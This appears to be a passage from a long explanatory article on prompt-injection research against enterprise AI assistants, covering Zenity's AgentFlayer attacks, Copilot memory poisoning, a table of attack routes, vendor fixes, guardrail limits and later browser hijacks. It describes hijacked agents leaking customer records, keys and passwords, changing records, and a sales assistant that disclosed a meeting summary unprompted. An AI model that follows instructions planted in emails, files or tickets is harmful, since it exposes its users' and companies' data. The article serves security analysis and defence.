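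Rehberger also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, so that it would leak passwords the user typed in later conversations. This made the hijacking more like an installed program, because it kept working after the first attack. Microsoft reported that part fixed in December 2025, but the memory flaw that Varonis reported needed another patch in August 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to the memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company would have struggled to find out whether anyone had used the method on it.

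Rehberger's advice is more specific than the slides'. Copilot has to read private data and messages from strangers to be useful, so the practical option is to limit its contact with the outside world. A company can't do much to impose this limit itself, because Microsoft decides which addresses Copilot's screen may contact. The limit also wouldn't help against the false bank details, which didn't need to leave the company.

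Outsiders already try to influence assistants in practice. Microsoft has observed companies putting prompts into links to AI assistants, hoping the assistants will remember the companies and recommend them. This is closer to advertising than to theft, but it uses the same kind of link as SearchLeak and targets the same kind of memory Rehberger altered.

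## Attacks on AI agents that need no user action

In the bank details attack on Copilot, an employee had to ask a question and then pay the wrong account. An agent can make both steps unnecessary. If it starts work whenever an email arrives, the attacker's email can both trigger it and give it instructions. If it has tools for sending email or changing records, it can do the damage without anyone believing its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, also regards this mix of outside data, tools and independent action as a new class of security problem.

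Raz's talk "0click Enterprise compromise – thank you, AI!", given on 9 August 2025, was about attacks that need no user action. According to WHY2025's abstract, an outsider without a password could get in and out "with a single prompt". The hijacked assistant could spread the attacker's instructions through company documents and send data out by displaying an image, as in EchoLeak.

Bargury and Sharbat had presented this research at Black Hat three days earlier under the name AgentFlayer, according to Zenity Labs (2025). They also wrote the detailed accounts of the attacks, and Raz later published a Spanish version of AgentFlayer on the company's blog.

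### Which attacks needed a click

Raz's abstract lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Copilot, custom agents and Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's sales and support software. Bargury's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) adds Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, and describes what each attack required.

| Product | How the attacker's text gets in | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent | An email to the agent's inbox | Nothing | The agent emails customer records to the attacker |
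| ChatGPT linked to Google Drive | A shared file | Asks ChatGPT to work on the file | ChatGPT finds secret access keys in the user's Drive and leaks them |
| Cursor linked to Jira, a task tracker | A support request that automatically becomes a Jira ticket | Asks Cursor to look at tickets | Cursor leaks login details from the programmer's computer |
| Salesforce Einstein | A public support form | Asks about open cases | Einstein changes customers' email addresses, so their mail goes through the attacker's server |
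| Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | Asks for a summary or a supplier's details, then acts on the answer | The user opens a phishing link or gets the attacker's bank details |

Bargury classes the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as "1click" and all the others as "0click", meaning that the user has no practical way to protect themselves. That definition is fair to a sales representative who asks Einstein about open cases, since doing so is part of the job. It is less useful for estimating risk, because every "0click" attack except the one on Copilot Studio still needed someone at the company to use the assistant, and the attacker had to wait for the right question. The Einstein attack also worked only on users who had enabled an optional action.

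OpenAI blocked the injection used against ChatGPT and paid Zenity $1,111. Zenity told SecurityWeek that Microsoft had also fixed the Copilot Studio attack, but that vendors had marked the remaining findings "won't fix" (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, 2025). That is a harsh summary of Salesforce's reply, which Bargury published. Salesforce wrote that its engineers were working on a fix, declined to give a date and closed the ticket. It later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the issue on 11 July, almost four weeks before the Black Hat talk. Google said it had recently added layers of defence that fixed this type of problem.

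Cursor's response amounted to "won't fix." The company called the attack a known issue and advised users to connect Cursor only to sources with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a ticket system, which programmers use partly to read reports from outsiders.

Public forms remained a problem after Salesforce's fix. Zenity Labs has since published SalesBleed, in which Alex Apostolov and three colleagues used a web form for sales enquiries to steal data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. They classed this attack as zero-click too.

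### A copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent

Sharbat's attack on a Copilot Studio agent is the clearest case of an attack that needs no user action. Microsoft had published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. The agent read incoming emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right employee. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025), Sharbat describes attacking a simplified copy of this agent that Zenity had connected to a file of account owners and a Salesforce customer database.

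The attacker first emailed the agent and got it to reply with the names of its files and tools. The attacker then asked for the file of account owners by name, and the agent emailed back its full contents, about ten rows. Another email told the agent to use its Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of customer records. Nobody had to approve the lookup or the reply, because the agent was meant to handle email without waiting for a person.

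Bargury's summary calls this the theft of "the Company's entire CRM", its whole customer database. Sharbat's article shows only as many records as fitted into one email, and Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. An attacker could presumably repeat the request, but a large database would take many emails, which would give the company more chances to notice. The target was Zenity's own copy, so the experiment shows a weakness in the design but not a loss of McKinsey's data.

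Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and released a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000. Zenity checked that its original emails no longer worked. From these tests, Sharbat concluded that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious text. Someone could still get past it with different wording, another language or a harmless-looking topic.

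Tony Redmond, who covers Microsoft 365 for Office 365 for IT Pros, admitted that he is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because too many companies exaggerate to improve their reputations, but he took this one seriously because Microsoft had. Microsoft's response is good evidence that the attack worked, but it doesn't show how many companies were exposed. Bargury says the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but he doesn't say how many of them accepted email from strangers and could also open customer records.

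Redmond also doubted that a company would find such an attack in its logs, because administrators would have to know what to look for. He still thought banning employees from building agents would be an overreaction, and suggested that only a small group build them and that someone review each agent before publication.

Sharbat advises makers to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This works for an agent that serves colleagues, but a customer-service agent has to accept email from strangers. A limit on outgoing email might suit it better. If the agent only forwards requests to employees, the mail system could block its email to anyone outside the company. The attacker's email would still hijack the agent, but the agent couldn't email the customer records outside the company.

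### Filters and hard limits

In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, Bargury calls guardrails such as Microsoft's classifier "soft boundaries", which make an attack less likely to succeed. A hard boundary, such as the limit on outgoing email, is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone may notice a hundred strange emails. But the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent, much as Zenity did, and send only the email that worked.

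Researchers outside Zenity also doubt that filters are enough. In *When Guardrails Arent Enough*, another Black Hat talk, Brauchler (2025) described guardrails as statistical measures that can add protection but shouldn't be the main security control. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticised developers for usually testing such defences against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have little commercial reason to make defences look worse than they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also warned users not to trust the new ChatGPT agents with sensitive data, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

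All this supports the first half of Raz's thesis, that prompt injection is not a bug the industry can fix. The case for the second half, that it is "a security problem we can manage", depends mostly on hard limits. Raz's abstract offers a comparison of the vendors' defences, including some that "successfully prevent the worst 0click attacks".

Schneier (2025) sounds much less hopeful in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The two views are compatible if managing the problem means accepting that an attacker will sometimes control the agent and restricting what the agent can do when that happens.

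Hard limits work better against some kinds of harm than others. Replying to Schneier's post, a reader named Matthias Urlichs pointed out that blocking data theft is fairly easy, but that it is much harder to stop hidden text from making an AI system omit obvious flaws when it summarizes a proposal. The false bank details are similar, since no data had to leave the company for that attack to work on Gemini or Copilot. A company could protect the payment by requiring an employee to confirm new bank details by phone, but this would not stop the AI system from giving the false details.

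### The GenAI Attack Matrix

Raz's abstract also offers companies the GenAI Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue of attack techniques that Bargury launched in October 2024. In Zenity Labs' *TTPs.ai for GenAI-Targeted Attacks* (2024), he explained that Microsoft first responded to the team's Copilot attacks by blocking their exact prompts, which didn't help much because other prompts were easy to find.

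Bargury's alternative comes from modern antivirus software, which watches what programs do as well as looking for known malicious files. For Sharbat's attack, this would mean ignoring the email's wording and raising an alarm when an agent reads many customer records and then writes to an unknown address. The matrix names such steps so that companies can check whether they would notice each one. It covers malicious insiders, outside attackers and "confused AI doing the wrong thing".

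MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used lists of attackers' methods, has adopted part of the catalogue. In March 2025 it added eight techniques and four subtechniques from Zenity's matrix to ATLAS, its list for AI, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. Zenity, which now calls its project the AI Agents Attack Matrix, later contributed techniques specific to agents. In one of them, the agent hides stolen data in a normal-looking action, such as an update to a customer record.

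Bargury's catalogue lists techniques that researchers have shown to be possible, unlike MITRE's older ATT&CK list, which records what real attackers have done. He wanted to document techniques before criminals used them, which is sensible when companies adopt AI so quickly. But a security team with a limited budget can't use the catalogue to find out which attacks are common.

### Raz's posts for Zenity Labs

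Raz's own writing is more about how people come to rely on AI than about particular exploits. Apart from the Spanish versions of AgentFlayer and PleaseFix, Raz has published four posts on the Zenity Labs blog. "AI Agents: The New Frontier for Security Researchers" appeared on 7 February 2025, "Autonomous Copilots: Is your Copilot flying solo?" on 1 June, "LLM vs. LLM: It's a MAD world" on 10 June, and "Clawdbot: More than you bargained for?" in January 2026.

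In Zenity Labs' *AI Agents*, Raz argues that people trust chatbots too much because the programs converse like humans. A friend of Raz's who taught at a college asked students to summarise an essay without using ChatGPT. The friend had added a line of invisible text to the essay, saying that a rude Aramaic word was one of its most important points. Every paper the students handed in included the word. Raz doesn't give the class size, which may have been small, but the story is a good example of indirect prompt injection succeeding even though the users had every chance to check the output.

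An agent removes that chance because it acts without waiting for approval. Raz also repeats the complaint from the hack.lu talk that logs don't separate an AI system's actions from the user's, and adds that an innocent employee may get the blame.

Zenity Labs' *Autonomous Copilots* reports that in April 2025, the AI assistant in a sales tool emailed Raz roughly half an hour before Raz had a call with a software vendor about a security flaw. Zenity used the tool, but Raz did not. The assistant had mistaken the call for part of a sales deal and sent Raz a summary of an earlier meeting about that deal. Raz was senior enough to see the information, but a junior colleague taking the call might not have been.

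Raz wanted to know how the tool had learned about the call, why it had connected the call with the deal and whether it could have sent the same summary to someone outside the company. The post recommends reading the manual, checking the default settings and including the agent in the company's risk assessment, and ends by warning that the threat "is already happening". The agent disclosed information without being asked, but no attacker was involved, so the incident is evidence for the "confused AI" part of the matrix and not for prompt injection.

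Zenity Labs' *Clawdbot* describes a personal assistant that runs continuously on the user's own computer and can handle email, files and messages. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* notes that the project changed its name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026, the day Raz's post appeared, and to OpenClaw two days later. Raz worries most about how easy the assistant is to install. The installer sets up a persistent server, and the assistant is not sandboxed by default. An employee can set it up at work without telling the security team, which may have no tool to detect it. The low-code apps Zenity studied earlier created much the same problem, but Clawdbot can also run commands on the computer.

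Raz cites reports of hundreds of Clawdbot servers visible on the internet, most of them unsecured, and of one user who counted 7,922 attacks in a weekend. Automated scanners probe almost any server open to the internet, so that count doesn't mean thousands of people were trying to hijack an AI assistant. Raz also warns that a single malicious input could cause serious damage. Better evidence for this came soon afterwards, on 4 February, when Stav Cohen and João Donato of Zenity Labs published a way to plant a backdoor in OpenClaw through indirect prompt injection.

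### Attacks outside the laboratory

When SecurityWeek asked Google about AgentFlayer in August 2025, the company replied that prompt injection was largely a subject of academic research on hypothetical attacks and was rarely seen in practice. Zenity's demonstrations couldn't refute this, since the researchers had attacked their own accounts and copies. But at least one real incident had occurred by then. In July, Zenity Labs had published Bargury's reconstruction of how a rogue change to the code of Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, led to a prompt injection. That attack came through the product's own code, however, rather than through an email or document that the assistant read for a user.

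The evidence was stronger by February 2026, when Avishai Efrat reported real attempts to manipulate AI agents through text on Moltbook, a network where agents interact with each other. In a separate post listed by Zenity Labs, Cohen and Donato described how untrusted content on Moltbook had triggered more than 1,000 agent endpoints around the world. Google's description of such attacks as hypothetical is no longer accurate. However, an attacker on Moltbook knows that agents will read the text, while someone who emails a company usually has to guess whether an agent will read it.

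Zenity has also set up sensors that record attacks on AI systems. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* mentions thousands of real attempts. But the attackers it describes were exploiting flaws in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, or taking over exposed AI servers to run their own operations. This is closer to ordinary server hacking than to the attacks in Raz's talk, so counting it as prompt injection would exaggerate how often companies face prompt injection.

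Schulhoff, who helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, doesn't think AI systems are safe, but argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most people should stop doing offensive research on them. One more successful injection does add little to what researchers already know, but it can still matter to a particular product's customers, who may get a patch as a result, as Copilot Studio's customers did. Zenity's researchers now partly accept that a different kind of evidence is needed. One of their 2026 posts, listed by Zenity Labs, argues that AI security research should move "Out of the Lab and Into the Wild".

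However, they have continued to hack products. In March 2026, Cohen showed that one calendar invitation could make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, give an attacker access to the user's password vault without a click from the user. Cohen also hijacked OpenAI's Atlas browser with one comment posted on X. According to Zenity Labs, the browser then sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card.
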